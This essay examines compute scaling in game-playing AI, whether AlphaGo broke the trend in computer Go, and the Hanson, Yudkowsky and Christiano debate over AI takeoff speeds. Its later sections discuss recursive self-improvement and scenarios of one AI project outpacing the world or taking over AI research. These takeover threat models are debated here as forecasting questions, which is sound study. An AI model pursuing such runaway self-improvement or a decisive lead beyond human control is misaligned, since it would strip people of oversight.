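None of these projects varied compute systematically. Doing so takes hundreds of training runs, which was impractical with AlphaZero. Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, therefore used a smaller game, Hex. Two players take turns placing tokens on a diamond-shaped board, and the first to connect their two sides wins. The rules are the same on a board of any size, so Jones could make the game harder by making the board bigger.

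Jones trained about 200 AlphaZero-style networks on boards from 3×3 to 9×9, varying their size and length of training, and saved 2,800 snapshots. The snapshots played some 700 million games against one another. The training took about 500 hours on a consumer graphics card. Another program, MoHex, can play perfectly on these boards. Jones set its rating to zero, which gave him a fixed reference point that Go programs don't have.

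In a single run, the network plays randomly for a while, improves quickly and then levels off, so its rating follows an S-shaped curve. Jones took the best rating any run reached at each amount of compute. This frontier is nearly flat at first, then rises in a straight line when compute is plotted on a logarithmic scale, and levels off at perfect play. On the straight part, ten times the compute adds about 500 Elo points. A player with twice as much training compute as its opponent wins roughly two games in three.

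Larger boards move the line without changing its slope. Each extra row and column multiplies the compute needed for perfect play by about seven, so a 9×9 board needs around 120,000 times as much as a 3×3 board. Jones also predicted the frontiers on larger boards well from those he fitted to small boards, and his predictions improved as he added board sizes.

Before the experiment, he was unsure whether performance would show spikes, which might mean that a network had learned some key insight. He found no spikes, but he added that this might be peculiar to Hex and its simple rules.

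Jones checked whether the straight line was a product of the rating system by rating every snapshot only on its games against one top player, which rules out cycles among weaker programs. The frontier became noisier but kept its shape, with a slope of 600 points instead of 500. So the straight line looks real, but its slope is approximate.

Jones also describes a toy model, credited to the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano, that gives almost the same result. Each player draws one random number per unit of compute, and the player with the highest number wins. A player with twice as many draws as its opponent has exactly a two-in-three chance of winning. Training in Hex may amount to sampling strategies and keeping the best one, but Jones doesn't claim the match is more than a coincidence.

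### Connect Four, Pentago and the limits of one exchange rate

A straight line on an Elo chart is a power law in disguise. The Elo formula can be rewritten by giving each player a strength γ, so that A's expected score against B is A's share of their combined strength. A rating is then 400 times the base-10 logarithm of γ. If ratings rise by a fixed amount for each tenfold increase in compute *C*, strength must grow as a power of compute, *C*<sup>α</sup>, and

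$$E_A = \frac{1}{1 + (C_B/C_A)^{\alpha}}$$

Ten times the compute adds 400α points. Neumann and Gros (2022) made this connection in *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model* and measured α in two other games, Connect Four and Pentago (in which players try to line up five tokens on a board with rotating quarters). They rated 1,326 trained programs in Connect Four and 714 in Pentago. In both games α was 0.55, compared with about 1.3 for Jones's data.

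| | Hex | Connect Four and Pentago |
|---|---|---|
| Exponent α | about 1.3 | 0.55 |
| Elo points for ten times the compute | about 520 | 220 |
| Expected score with twice the opponent's compute | 71% | 59% |
| Compute needed to gain 1,000 points | about 80 times | about 35,000 times |

The last row shows how much the exponent matters. Neumann and Gros don't know why the games differ so much. The cause could be the games themselves or the networks, since Jones made his networks deeper and wider, while they only made theirs wider. They also expect that tuning the training settings could change the numbers, and they put more weight on the existence of a power law than on the value of its exponent. That seems right to me, so the figure of 500 points per tenfold increase in compute shouldn't be treated as a constant and applied to Go.

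They also worked out how best to divide a given amount of compute between network size and training. With ten times the compute, the best network is about four times larger, and the rest of the increase goes into training. By this rule, AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero used networks up to a hundred times too small for the compute DeepMind used to train them. Both programs' training curves are nearly flat for a long stretch at the end, as one would expect if a small network had learned most of what it could. But the rule comes from much simpler games and a different type of network. DeepMind also had a practical reason to keep its networks small, because a program with a smaller network can search more positions in the same time.

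*AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) extends this work to checkers and the African board game Oware, where the scaling holds at least in part. It connects the power laws to how often positions occur. A few appear in many games while most are very rare, much like words in a language. If networks learn common positions first, each further gain has to come from rarer ones and takes more computing power.

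### Training or search?

Programs can also use compute to search during play. Without search, AlphaGo Zero's network had a rating of 3,055, a little below AlphaGo Fan. With five seconds of search per move, the same network reached 5,185. Search therefore added more than 2,000 points, about as much as the gap between AlphaGo Fan and the finished AlphaGo Zero.

Jones measured how far extra training compute can replace search in 9×9 Hex, using searches of between 1 and 512 positions. Each tenfold increase in training compute let him cut the search by a factor of about 15 without losing strength, until the search was down to a single position. This surprised him at first, because search had seemed to need much less compute than training. His explanation is that a search only has to find a good move in one position, while training has to improve the network's play in all of them.

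Whether more training or more search is the better use of computing power depends on how many games the program will play. Suppose training takes a million units of computing power and search takes one unit per game. Ten times as much training takes nine million more units and saves 14/15 of a unit per game, so it reduces total computation only after about 9.6 million games. For a single match against a champion, extra search is clearly the better choice.

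A fixed network's playing strength levels off as the search grows, but the curve is still predictable. *Broken Neural Scaling Laws* (2022) fits part of Jones's search data with a formula that allows the slope to change, and the formula accurately predicts the rest.

### Abrupt in days, smooth in compute?

Plotting compute in tenfold steps straightens the curve of a single training run. Switching from hours to compute isn't enough by itself, because on the same hardware ten hours is simply ten times as much compute as one hour. Suppose a program gains 500 points with each tenfold increase in compute. It gains 500 points between the first hour and the tenth, or about 56 an hour, and another 500 by the hundredth hour, at less than 6 an hour. Plotted in hours, this looks like rapid progress followed by a stall, although the gain per tenfold increase is constant.

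Strength mostly rises smoothly with compute, at least in the small games where researchers have tested it. The main exception is at the start. In Hex, programs below a certain amount of compute play no better than random, and improvement begins fairly sharply above that threshold, which is higher on larger boards. A smoothly rising rating can also hide uneven progress in particular skills. AlphaGo Zero, for example, discovered ladders only late in training. Each smooth curve also describes a single method given more compute, and a better network design can raise strength at every level of compute. AlphaGo Zero's design added 1,200 rating points, a gain that would have taken about 250 times the compute at the rate measured in Hex.

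Even when a program's strength rises smoothly with compute, the winner of its matches can change suddenly. To go from losing ten games for every win to winning ten for every loss, a program has to gain 800 points. At 500 points for each tenfold increase in compute, that takes 40 times the compute. A developer who adds a little compute each year would see the matches gradually become closer and then turn in the program's favor, while one who makes the whole increase at once would go from a program that nearly always loses to one that nearly always wins.

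## Did AlphaGo break the trend in computer Go?

A program that improves at a constant rate will eventually overtake its rivals, so AlphaGo's victories alone don't show that progress in computer Go sped up. Showing that requires comparing AlphaGo's strength with the trend among earlier programs. AI Impacts measures departures from a trend by how many years early an advance came. According to *Discontinuous progress in technological trends*, the group's finished case studies include chess but not Go, although it listed Go, adjusted for hardware, as a particularly important case to check.

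### Counting the years

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) calls a discontinuity moderate if the advance came 10 to 100 years early and large if it came more than 100 years early. The group's example, a jump from 600 to 800 units that came 95 years early, is therefore only moderate.

Choosing the earlier rate of progress to compare with is the hard part. At AI Impacts, a researcher picks a starting year by judgement and takes the average rate from there to the latest point, rather than fitting a line through all the data. If a quantity was flat from 1900 to 1967 and then climbed steeply, the researcher may ignore everything before 1967. A single fast step leaves the expected rate mostly unchanged. After two in a row, the group usually treats the faster pace as the new trend, and further gains at that pace no longer count as earlier than expected.

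The result also depends on the scale used to measure progress. *Discontinuous progress in technological trends* applies the same arithmetic to the record time for going around the Earth. Yuri Gagarin's orbit in 1961 came one year ahead of the trend if each hour saved counts equally, but 27.5 years ahead if each halving of the time counts equally.

Researchers decide whether a discontinuity is "robust" by subjective judgement, not a statistical test. That judgement depends at least as much on how regular the earlier data were as on the size of the jump.

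### Chess, where the record is good

The Swedish Chess Computer Association has rated chess programs for decades by playing them against one another on standard hardware. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* takes the best rating at the end of each year from 1984 to 2018 and assumes a linear trend. The largest departure from that trend was in 2008, when the best rating came four years early.

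Even that jump came partly from faster computers, as Grace (2013) explains in *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, a study of how quickly software improves. The association switched to computers with twice the processor speed and four times as many cores, and the average program gained 120 points. At about the same time, a new program, Deep Rybka 3, took the lead. It also produced a large jump on two other rating lists that had not changed their hardware, so part of the gain came from better software.

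People disagree about what a linear trend in Elo means. A blog post from CITP, Princeton's technology policy centre, used the straight line in chess to argue that exponential growth in computer speed can produce less than exponential growth in performance. Some readers replied that steady gains in Elo amount to exponential gains in quality. AI Impacts' calculation shows that the best rating rose at a very regular pace, but it doesn't settle that dispute.

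### Go, where it isn't

Nobody kept a comparable record for Go. Most of the evidence comes from games against people, often with a handicap, and from ranks on the online server KGS. Amateur ranks run from 30 kyu for a beginner up to 1 kyu, then from 1 dan upwards. A difference of one rank corresponds to roughly one handicap stone, an extra stone the weaker player has on the board at the start.

At the end of 1997, the leading program, Handtalk, played three trainee professionals who each gave it 11 stones, and won two of the games. computer-go.info's *A graphical representation of the increasing strength of computer Go programs* counts the trainees as 6 dan, which puts Handtalk at about 6 kyu. Progress was uneven in this period. In one competition, the smallest handicap with which a program had beaten a strong young player fell from 17 stones to 13 in one year, but at another time it stayed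 the same for three years. From about 2000 to 2006, faster processors hardly helped Go programs because the search methods of the time couldn't make good use of them. In 2006, Monte Carlo tree search made it possible for programs to benefit from faster processors.

A version of the program Zen then climbed quickly on KGS. *Computers are very good at the game of Go* lists it at 1 dan in 2009, 3 dan in 2010, 4 dan in 2011 and 5 dan in 2012. By March 2012, programs had reached 6 dan. A player in the forum thread *Computers reach 6d on KGS* (2012) recalled that many had expected programs to enter the dan grades and then stall, "but it just hasn't happened". Programs did stall soon afterwards, and the best commercial ones that DeepMind tested in 2015, Crazy Stone and Zen, were still ranked 6 dan.

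Grace estimated that Go programs improved by about one stone a year for three decades. Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022), in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, found that programs had gained an average of 84 Elo points a year since the 1970s. They used the European scale, on which an amateur grade (one stone) is 100 points, so the two estimates nearly agree.

### How early was AlphaGo?

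In *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*, Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016) rated AlphaGo in a tournament with other programs. They anchored the scale to Fan Hui's published rating of 2,908. About 230 points on this scale correspond to one amateur dan on KGS, and the last column of the table uses this conversion.

| Program | Hardware used to play | Elo rating | Grades above Crazy Stone |
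|---|---|---|---|
| Zen | 8 processors | 1,888 | −0.2 |
| Crazy Stone | 32 processors | 1,929 | 0 |
| AlphaGo | 48 processors, 1 graphics chip | 2,181 | 1.1 |
| AlphaGo | 48 processors, 2 graphics chips | 2,738 | 3.5 |
| AlphaGo | 48 processors, 8 graphics chips | 2,890 | 4.2 |
| AlphaGo, many machines | 1,202 processors, 176 graphics chips | 3,140 | 5.3 |

The version of AlphaGo that beat Fan Hui ran on many machines. How many years early it came depends on the earlier rate of progress. The next table uses Crazy Stone in 2015 as the last point before it, so we subtract almost no elapsed time from the years AlphaGo's improvement would have taken at the earlier rate.

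| Period used for the trend | Grades gained per year | AlphaGo, 1 graphics chip | AlphaGo, 8 graphics chips | AlphaGo, many machines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1997–2015 (6 kyu to 6 dan) | 0.61 | 1.8 years early | 6.8 years early | 8.6 years early |
| 2009–2015 (1 dan to 6 dan) | 0.83 | 1.3 years early | 5.0 years early | 6.3 years early |
| 2009–2012 (1 dan to 5 dan) | 1.33 | 0.8 years early | 3.1 years early | 3.9 years early |

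None of these reaches AI Impacts' ten-year threshold, though most of the figures for eight chips or more exceed the four years that stand out in the chess record. The stall after 2012 makes it especially hard to choose a trend. A trend that starts in 2012 has a rate of zero, so any improvement would be infinitely early. AI Impacts, however, doesn't count catching up after a standstill as a discontinuity. If the last advance before AlphaGo was reaching 6 dan in March 2012, and the expected pace was Grace's one grade a year, then AlphaGo made 5.3 years of progress in 3.6 years and came less than two years early.

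AlphaGo's 1,211-point lead over Crazy Stone can't be divided directly by Thompson and colleagues' 84 points a year, because a grade is worth 100 points on their scale and about 230 on DeepMind's. Dividing without converting gives more than 14 years, which overstates the lead.

The strongest numerical case for a break comes from later versions of AlphaGo. AlphaGo Master, which beat top professionals online in January 2017, had a rating of 4,858, or 12.7 grades above Crazy Stone using the same conversion from ratings to amateur grades. At one grade a year, that is nearly 13 years of progress in the 15 months after the Fan Hui match. Master came about 11 years early if the whole gain is treated as a single advance, but no step was more than about five years early if the versions that played Fan Hui and Lee Sedol are counted as separate records. DeepMind's decision to reveal intermediate versions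 therefore makes the trend look less broken. The total is rough because the calculation applies a conversion for amateur grades to ratings well beyond those of the strongest humans.

It's hard to call the result robust in AI Impacts' sense. The Go record combines several national and online rating systems, and its games range from a November 2014 event on two-core laptops to AlphaGo's match on more than a thousand processors eleven months later. In Thompson and colleagues' data, predicting a Go program's strength from its computing power gives a typical error of nearly 400 points, or about four amateur grades, compared with 180 points for chess. With this much scatter, a lead of four or five grades is weaker evidence of a break than it would be in a cleaner trend.

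### What hardware contributes

Better hardware had been making Go and chess programs stronger long before AlphaGo. Chess programs had improved by around 50 Elo points a year over four decades. In both games, Grace found noisy evidence consistent with hardware accounting for about half of the progress and software for the rest.

For Go, Grace relied on experiments in which programs played with different amounts of computation. In the middle of the range, a program won about 65% of its games against a copy with half as much computing power, so each doubling added roughly 100 rating points. Further doublings added progressively less. Thompson and colleagues found that the computing power of Go programs had doubled about once a year since 1990. Together, these figures imply that hardware contributed at most about 100 points a year, or a little under half of a 230-point grade. This fits Grace's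 estimate.

Thompson and colleagues' own results look more favourable to hardware, at least in chess. Ten times the computing power was associated with 242 more rating points in chess and 246 in Go, and differences in computing power explained 88% of the variation in chess ratings and 49% in Go. But later programs had both faster computers and better software, so these percentages include much of the software's contribution and can't be read as hardware's share of progress. Thompson and colleagues also cite a counterexample, in which a modern chess program running on an ordinary 1994 PC would have played at Garry Kasparov's level, several years before Deep Blue did so with vastly more computing power.

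### Brundage's case, and the case against it

Just before AlphaGo's match against Lee Sedol, the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage argued in *AlphaGo and AI Progress* (2016) that the program was less of a leap than it seemed. He pointed out that the largest version used 280 graphics chips and 1,920 processors, far more than any earlier Go program on record. With a single graphics chip, AlphaGo was only slightly stronger than Crazy Stone and Zen, and possibly no stronger than an experimental version of Zen that briefly reached 7 dan in January 2016.

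DeepMind also had 15 to 20 people on the project, while most Go programs came from individuals, pairs or small university groups. It trained AlphaGo on a large collection of human games, which may have helped. Other programs were already improving through neural networks. Facebook's darkforest, with one or two people working on it, had risen two or three grades in a few months. Brundage therefore proposed keeping separate records for what a small team can do with modest hardware and what a large team can do with a lot of hardware. AlphaGo's result belongs to the second record, and comparing it with Crazy Stone mixes the two. Martínez-Plumed, Avin and colleagues (2018), including Brundage, later argued more generally that measures of AI progress should include the resources used, such as data, expert knowledge, hardware and development time.

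The argument about effort is persuasive, but the argument about hardware depends heavily on the version of AlphaGo with one graphics chip. Adding a second chip raised AlphaGo's rating by 557 points. Going from two chips to eight added only 152, and going from eight to 280, with many more processors, added 278. The single-chip version therefore seems to have been limited by having too little graphics hardware, perhaps because 40 parallel search threads had to share the chip. With two graphics chips, which was not an unusual setup in 2015, AlphaGo was already 3.5 grades ahead of Crazy Stone.

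More hardware would not have closed that gap for the older programs either. At 100 points per doubling, Crazy Stone would have needed nearly ten doublings, or about 800 times the computing power, to match AlphaGo on one machine, and more with diminishing returns. Silver and colleagues also tested AlphaGo without its neural networks on the machine with 48 processors. Its rating fell from 2,890 to 1,457, well below Crazy Stone's. Without the networks, the program had no use for the graphics chips. The new method made the extra hardware valuable, so the gain can't be divided neatly between the two.

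Others looked only at playing strength and saw a clear break. Jon Diamond, the president of the British Go Association, called the victory over Fan Hui a "large, sudden jump in strength". In a passage that Issawiki's *AlphaGo as evidence of discontinuous takeoff* reproduces, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of advanced AI, argues that AlphaGo contained very little innovation relative to earlier AI technology "and yet it broke trends on Go performance". He accepts that most of its components already existed and that one can list gradual technical precursors, but says these wouldn't form a smooth line on a graph of playing ability.

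Much of this disagreement is about what to hold constant. Brundage asks whether AlphaGo was surprisingly strong for its hardware, data and staff. Yudkowsky's argument doesn't depend on whether a big budget explains the jump, because the world still got a much stronger Go program within a short time. The figures above support a modest break in playing strength by date, of perhaps two to nine years for the first version, and a smaller one after allowing for the effort. Issawiki also asks how good DeepMind's second-best attempt was, which public ratings can't show. If DeepMind had a series of slightly weaker private versions, part of the jump came from publishing only the finished program.

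### What people had predicted

Most of the forecasts people remember were too pessimistic. In 1997 the astrophysicist Piet Hut told the New York Times that it might take a hundred years or more for a computer to beat humans at Go. Rémi Coulom, who wrote the Go program Crazy Stone, expected it to take another decade. Silver and colleagues described beating a professional as "a feat previously thought to be at least a decade away".

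Other predictions came much closer. Around 2011, one player in the forum thread *Computers reach 5d on KGS* guessed that better-than-human play was "maybe 10 years" off, and about a year later another player, in *Provocative Question*, guessed at least five. About a year before AlphaGo's matches, Brundage asked Michael Bowling, whose group had essentially solved a form of two-player poker, and Bowling predicted superhuman Go within five years. Brundage knew of no rigorous survey of experts, so the common claim that AlphaGo came a decade ahead of expert opinion rests on a few selected quotations.

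In 2011 Hiroshi Yamashita made one of the few forecasts based on data. He extended the trend in computer Go and predicted that programs would overtake humans in four years, which Brundage counts as one year off. Extending the progress of the Go program Zen gives the same date. Zen gained four grades between 2009 and 2012, and at that pace it would have gone from 5 dan to 9 dan, roughly the level of a top professional, in 2015.

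Yamashita's success is weaker evidence of smooth progress than it looks, because a forecast can get the date right even when progress is very uneven. Programs fell behind his line after 2012, and Brundage concedes that someone who repeated the exercise in early 2015 would probably have predicted a later date. AlphaGo then rose above the line. Yamashita's forecast still did better than the experts' intuition, and Brundage's other extrapolation held up too. He extended AlphaGo's gains from hardware to about five minutes of thinking per move and got a rating near 3,500, around Lee Sedol's level, assuming no improvement in the program. DeepMind then improved the program, which beat Lee 4–1.

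### Thirty years of amateurs, then the professionals

AI Impacts has also measured how long AI took to go from the level of a human beginner to better than the best humans.

| Task | Beginner level | Past the best humans | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 1957 | 2006 | about 49 |
| Go | before 1987 | 2017 | over 30 |
| StarCraft | – | – | about 20 |
| Image recognition | 2012 | 2015 | 3 |

*Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (AI Impacts, 2020) dates the end of the crossing to 2006, when the program Rybka, rated 2,902, passed the highest rating any human had reached. It doesn't use 1997, when Deep Blue beat Kasparov, because winning one match doesn't prove a higher rating. *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (Grace, 2020) uses 2017 as the end date because AlphaGo beat the top-ranked player, Ke Jie, that May, and an even stronger version followed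 in October.

The three years for image recognition are less comparable. In AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020), the beginners were five people with a median accuracy of 81% on the task, and the expert was the better of two trained annotators, with an accuracy of about 95%. Hardly anyone practises sorting pictures into a thousand categories, so the gap between beginner and expert is probably much smaller than in chess or Go. The fast crossing also didn't require a large break in the trend. AlexNet, the neural network that first passed the beginners in 2012, was less than ten years ahead of the trend, although that trend was based on only two years of earlier contest results.

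In Go, even steady progress would have looked abrupt at the end. On computer-go.info's scale, the lowest professional grade equals about 6⅓ amateur dan and the highest equals 9 dan, so all professionals fit within 2⅔ amateur grades. A program that started as a 30-kyu beginner, 38 grades below 9 dan, and gained one grade a year would take 35 years to reach the weakest professionals and less than three more to pass the strongest. Anyone who only checked whether computers could beat professionals would see no progress for those 35 years. The professional range is wider in chess. If it starts at a rating of about 2,200, a program improving at the average pace from 1957 to 2006 would need around 15 years to get through it.

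The narrow professional range explains only part of how fast AlphaGo improved. In the five months between its matches against Fan Hui and Lee Sedol, its rating rose by 595 points, or about 2.6 amateur grades. That is almost the full width of the professional range, and at the old pace the gain would have taken two and a half years.

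## What did AlphaGo and AlphaGo Zero show about how fast AI could advance?

AlphaGo also became evidence in an older argument about whether a single AI project could race ahead of the rest of the world. The economist Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky debated this on a blog in late 2008, and *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects their posts. Hanson opened with an imaginary company, UberTool, which uses its tools to improve its tools, keeps the improvements secret, and comes out of hiding only when it can take over most industries. He thought the computer pioneer Douglas Engelbart had come closest to trying this. Engelbart's team built tools for building better tools and showed the public the mouse and hypertext in 1968, but it lost most of its funding a few years later and displaced hardly anyone. Hanson argued that good tools also needed "thousands of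 small insights" from a large community of builders and users. Yudkowsky put more weight on how quickly a project's output feeds back into its own ability, which he thought explained why human brains took over the world and Engelbart's team didn't.

Hanson and Yudkowsky were arguing about takeoff, the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. Hanson accepted that an economy based on AI could grow faster than today's, but he doubted that one small system could outgrow everybody else. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* compares his picture to the Industrial Revolution, in which many people improved many technologies over decades. Yudkowsky expected recursive self-improvement, in which an AI improves its own design, becomes better at improving designs as a result, and repeats the process. Whether this process keeps accelerating depends on how large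 an improvement each one makes possible. If each leads to another half as large, all the later improvements together add only as much as the first. If each leads to a larger one, progress accelerates until something else limits it, which the debaters called "foom".

### The argument from AlphaGo Zero

In October 2017, Yudkowsky, in *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, argued that DeepMind's new program was evidence for his side. His argument runs roughly as follows:

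1. On Hanson's view, any single AI project faces two obstacles. Ability in a field comes mostly from knowledge that builds up slowly, and an AI system needs many specialised components that different companies develop.
2. Go players had built up such knowledge over centuries, including joseki (standard sequences of moves), and experts taught it to children. AlphaGo Zero used none of it and played better than the versions that had learned from human games.
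3. AlphaGo Zero didn't need many components either. One network did the work of the earlier two, with no handcrafted Go features, and a single laboratory pulled ahead. If nobody else could build it, the reason was Google's special chips, DeepMind's skill in using existing ideas, or both.
4. In about two years, Go programs went from never having come close to beating a professional to being "so strongly superhuman they're not really bothering any more". No program redesigned itself along the way.
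5. AlphaGo Zero lacks whatever makes people so versatile. But if even an AI with that versatility would have to advance slowly, field by field, then progress without it shouldn't have looked like this.

Yudkowsky's 2008 case for foom, a very rapid rise in AI capability, had mostly been about recursive self-improvement. Now he was saying that a better and simpler design could produce something that looked like foom without recursive self-improvement.

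Self-play creates a feedback loop, but it only makes the program better at Go. DeepMind's researchers chose the network design and training method, and the program can't change either.

Yudkowsky admits that he didn't expect AlphaGo to improve so quickly. He lost money betting against it, and says that reality turned out more extreme than his own position. The result can still support his view over Hanson's if it was even less likely under Hanson's. Suppose such rapid progress in Go had a 10% chance if Yudkowsky was right and a 2% chance if Hanson was right. The result would then favour Yudkowsky's view five to one. But if Hanson's view was only about whole economies, the chance of such a jump in a game program might also be 10% under his view, and the result would favour neither.

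### Hanson: one more simple tool

Hanson thought his view allowed for jumps like this one. When Yudkowsky made a similar argument about the original AlphaGo, Hanson answered by comparing firms with nations. A small team working in secret can sometimes make a single product much better, but such large gains are rare. Most of the value of innovation comes from many small gains, which people find mainly through detailed practice and only occasionally through theory. A nation combines the work of many teams, so no single innovation changes its output much, and it grows more steadily than a firm. An AI that could do nearly all the mental work in an economy would need a range of abilities like a nation's. A Go program's range is like an ordinary product's, so an occasional big jump is normal.

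In 2017 Hanson added that simple tools with superhuman abilities were nothing new. Computers have long sorted lists better than people can, and linear regression, which fits a simple formula to data, is another such tool. He considered AlphaGo Zero an impressive new example and expected more. But he argued that programmers solve most problems with complicated combinations of simple tools, and that managing the complexity is usually the hard part. For one team to overtake the world, some last simple tool would have to make all that complexity unnecessary. Hanson admitted that he couldn't prove this would never happen, but he thought finding one more tool was very little evidence that it would.

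That seems too dismissive of AlphaGo Zero. As one reader replied to Hanson, the program replaced a more complicated combination of tools and played better than the combination had, rather than just adding to it. If simpler systems kept replacing complicated ones in ever wider fields, the need for complexity would no longer hold anyone back. One Go program can't settle whether that will happen. Another reader suggested watching for AI systems that become more capable over many years without becoming more complex. Hanson had earlier asked for something similar, a dataset of software projects showing that innovations in AI are unusually large and general.

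AlphaGo also fits Hanson's side of the 2008 debate better than Yudkowsky's account suggests. Hanson had said that one competitor is more likely to get far ahead of the others if resources are very unequal, if quality depends on a few crucial design choices, if competitors don't need one another's products, and if little information leaks between them. DeepMind had an unusually large team and a lot of hardware, and its choice of neural networks mattered a great deal.

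The secrecy condition failed because DeepMind published its methods, which other groups used to build strong programs such as KataGo. So AlphaGo is a good example of a laboratory getting ahead, but not of one keeping its lead. A developer that published nothing, as UberTool planned to do, might stay ahead for longer.

### Christiano: a neglected game

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano explains AlphaGo differently. He argues that Go programs could improve so much because there had been "extremely little investment in playing better go", and progress is easier on a problem that people have spent little money on. In his account, DeepMind put in much more engineering than any earlier Go project, used more computing power, and quickly made gains that had been available for some time. He and Yudkowsky discussed AlphaGo online in September 2021, and again a week later with Ajeya Cotra, who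 also works on AI forecasting.

Christiano would therefore compare the strength of Go programs with research spending as well as with the date, and he expected the resulting curve to be fairly regular. But during the second conversation he raised his estimate of DeepMind's lead over the earlier trend from about five years to about ten, and agreed that ten was "just a lot bigger than 5".

He expects important technologies to develop differently because they attract money before they become important. The Wright brothers' aeroplane came from a tiny effort, but aeroplanes had to become much better before they mattered much, and by then many people were working on them. The atomic bomb is the most abrupt example he accepts, and it took years and tens of billions of dollars. He expects companies to have invested trillions in AI by the time it can take over AI research, so that one laboratory can't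 suddenly make a decade's worth of neglected improvements. He concedes that if the automation of AI research went the way AlphaZero did, "then it would happen extremely fast".

Yudkowsky agrees that AlphaGo's parts were incremental, but he denies that ability grows in proportion to the number of parts in place. He argues that a project with 19 of the 20 insights it needs doesn't get 95% of the result, and that the Wright brothers' earlier prototypes weren't planes that flew a fifth as fast.

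He also doubts that investors reliably find neglected opportunities early. Financial markets have far more participants than AI research, yet in his view they reacted late to Covid and to the trouble at the Chinese company Evergrande. People can usually find a measure that makes a surprise look predictable in hindsight, and he worried that counting progress in handicap stones was one of these. Christiano had good answers to this worry. He used "stone" to mean a fixed number of Elo points, and his graph dated from before AlphaGo.

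The size of DeepMind's team supports Christiano's explanation. But he had no measured relationship between spending and progress in Go, and without one, extra effort can be used to explain a jump of any size. He also admitted that he didn't know in much detail what had happened.

Money alone doesn't explain AlphaGo's progress. Without its neural networks, AlphaGo was weaker than existing programs, and Facebook's tiny darkforest team had already used such networks to improve its program quickly. A more plausible explanation is that neglected fields contain valuable ideas that nobody has properly tried, so a small team can make a large gain and a large team can make a larger one.

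This version leaves open how to recognise a neglected idea in advance. Yudkowsky said that in 2015 he couldn't have predicted that the trend would break in Go. AI as a whole is no longer neglected, but researchers in a crowded field can still overlook a particular approach.

Yudkowsky and Christiano disagree less about timing than they seem to. Cotra pointed out that Yudkowsky had said AI might go from below human ability to above it in two hours if this happened in the middle of runaway self-improvement, or in a couple of years if it was more like scaling up AlphaGo. Christiano also expects it to take roughly a couple of years. AlphaGo is therefore an example of the slow end of Yudkowsky's range, and the case for the fast end has to come from recursive self-improvement, which Go programs never did.

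### What depends on Go being a game?

Go has fixed rules and a clear winner, and a program can play as many practice games as its computers allow. Yudkowsky's claim about human knowledge depends on all three. The rules already determine which moves win. People spent centuries working out the consequences of those rules, and a computer with enough time can do the work again from scratch. Most human knowledge can't be worked out from rules alone. A program can't find out how many patients will react badly to a new drug by playing against itself, because the answer depends on facts that somebody has to collect.

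Yudkowsky anticipated this objection and replied that people had the complete rules of Go too, yet still needed centuries to reach a level that AlphaGo Zero passed in three days. Anyone who expects the need for human knowledge to slow AI down, he argued, must now assume that the world outside Go contains facts that even a very fast AI can't learn quickly, and that AI can't pick up those facts from people, although people pick them up from one another. He wanted anyone making these assumptions to write them down and watch for evidence against them.

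It is reasonable to assume that collecting new facts will often be slow. If a drug's side effect takes two years to appear, a faster computer won't make patients develop it sooner. There was much less reason, even in 2017, to assume that AI couldn't learn what people already know.

Even in Go, discarding human knowledge improved play only on average. KataGo also learned by self-play, and it loses to the ring attack. It isn't clear that training on human games would have fixed this, but a program that learns a subject from scratch can outperform experts overall and still miss something a beginner would notice.

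Go itself also accounts for much of the speed of the gains. AlphaGo Zero could play millions of practice games within days, and every game had a clear winner. The same learning method would progress very slowly in a field where each attempt takes a month and experts disagree about the result. Yudkowsky's description of a leap from below professional level to far above it also makes the change sound bigger than it was, because the range of skill among Go professionals is so narrow.

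AlphaGo shows that progress needn't slow down near the human level. Nothing in the rules of Go makes it harder to improve beyond the best human players. Programs might also surpass people in other fields if success there can be measured without relying on human judgement. A program that only imitates experts has no obvious way to surpass them.

Yudkowsky's point about simple designs could hold even without the evidence from Go, because a general learning method doesn't need separate expert-built parts for each field, as long as the field provides something to learn from. But AlphaGo Zero was weak evidence that such a method existed, because its search requires the exact position that each move will lead to. A program can compute this in Go but not in a negotiation. The same method later worked for chess and shogi, but those games have the same convenient features.

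Hanson's and Christiano's arguments hardly depend on the rules of Go. Hanson's is about the difference between one narrow product and an economy, and Christiano's is about how much effort people had already made. AI systems with a much wider range of abilities and much larger budgets would test both arguments.

### Language models and human knowledge

Language models learn in almost the opposite way from AlphaGo Zero. AlphaGo Zero trained without any human games, while language models start by training on as much human writing as their developers can use. A program couldn't learn contract law or the history of Portugal by playing against itself, because neither can be derived from a set of rules. In 2017 Yudkowsky said AlphaGo Zero seemed to have borne out a line he had used before, that "our accumulated skills are crap", but those skills are the main raw material for language models.

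This supports Hanson's view that accumulated knowledge matters. But he expected that knowledge to slow AI down because he assumed AI couldn't acquire it quickly, and that assumption has turned out to be wrong. Pre-training covers law, chemistry and programming together within months, without anyone having to build a separate component for each. A system that can read the human record doesn't need the centuries it took people to produce it.

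Hanson's point about complexity is harder to judge. A trained language model is very complex, with billions of adjustable settings, but its basic design and training rule are quite simple. Hanson expected that people would have to build and manage the complexity themselves. Instead, training produces most of it, which is closer to what Yudkowsky expected. Hanson also estimated in 2017 that, at past rates of progress, human-level AI might take centuries. That estimate is very hard to defend now that single models handle so many kinds of work.

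Language models have so far developed more as Hanson and Christiano expected, with no single project leaving everyone else behind as DeepMind did in Go. Anthropic and OpenAI were sharing the lead in November 2026. This could change if a laboratory made a large advance and kept it secret.

In the 2021 discussion, Yudkowsky and Christiano drew opposite lessons from GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. Yudkowsky thought its generality refuted Hanson, who had expected AI to stay tied to particular fields. But he also called that generality shallow, because he thought such models absorbed huge numbers of overlapping patterns and didn't yet generalise much beyond them. He expected anything deeper to require a major change in design. Christiano thought the industry's growth was becoming more predictable, and that new ideas improved models about as much as modest increases in size did. He expected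 the same approach, with a few adjustments, to produce most of the remaining progress.

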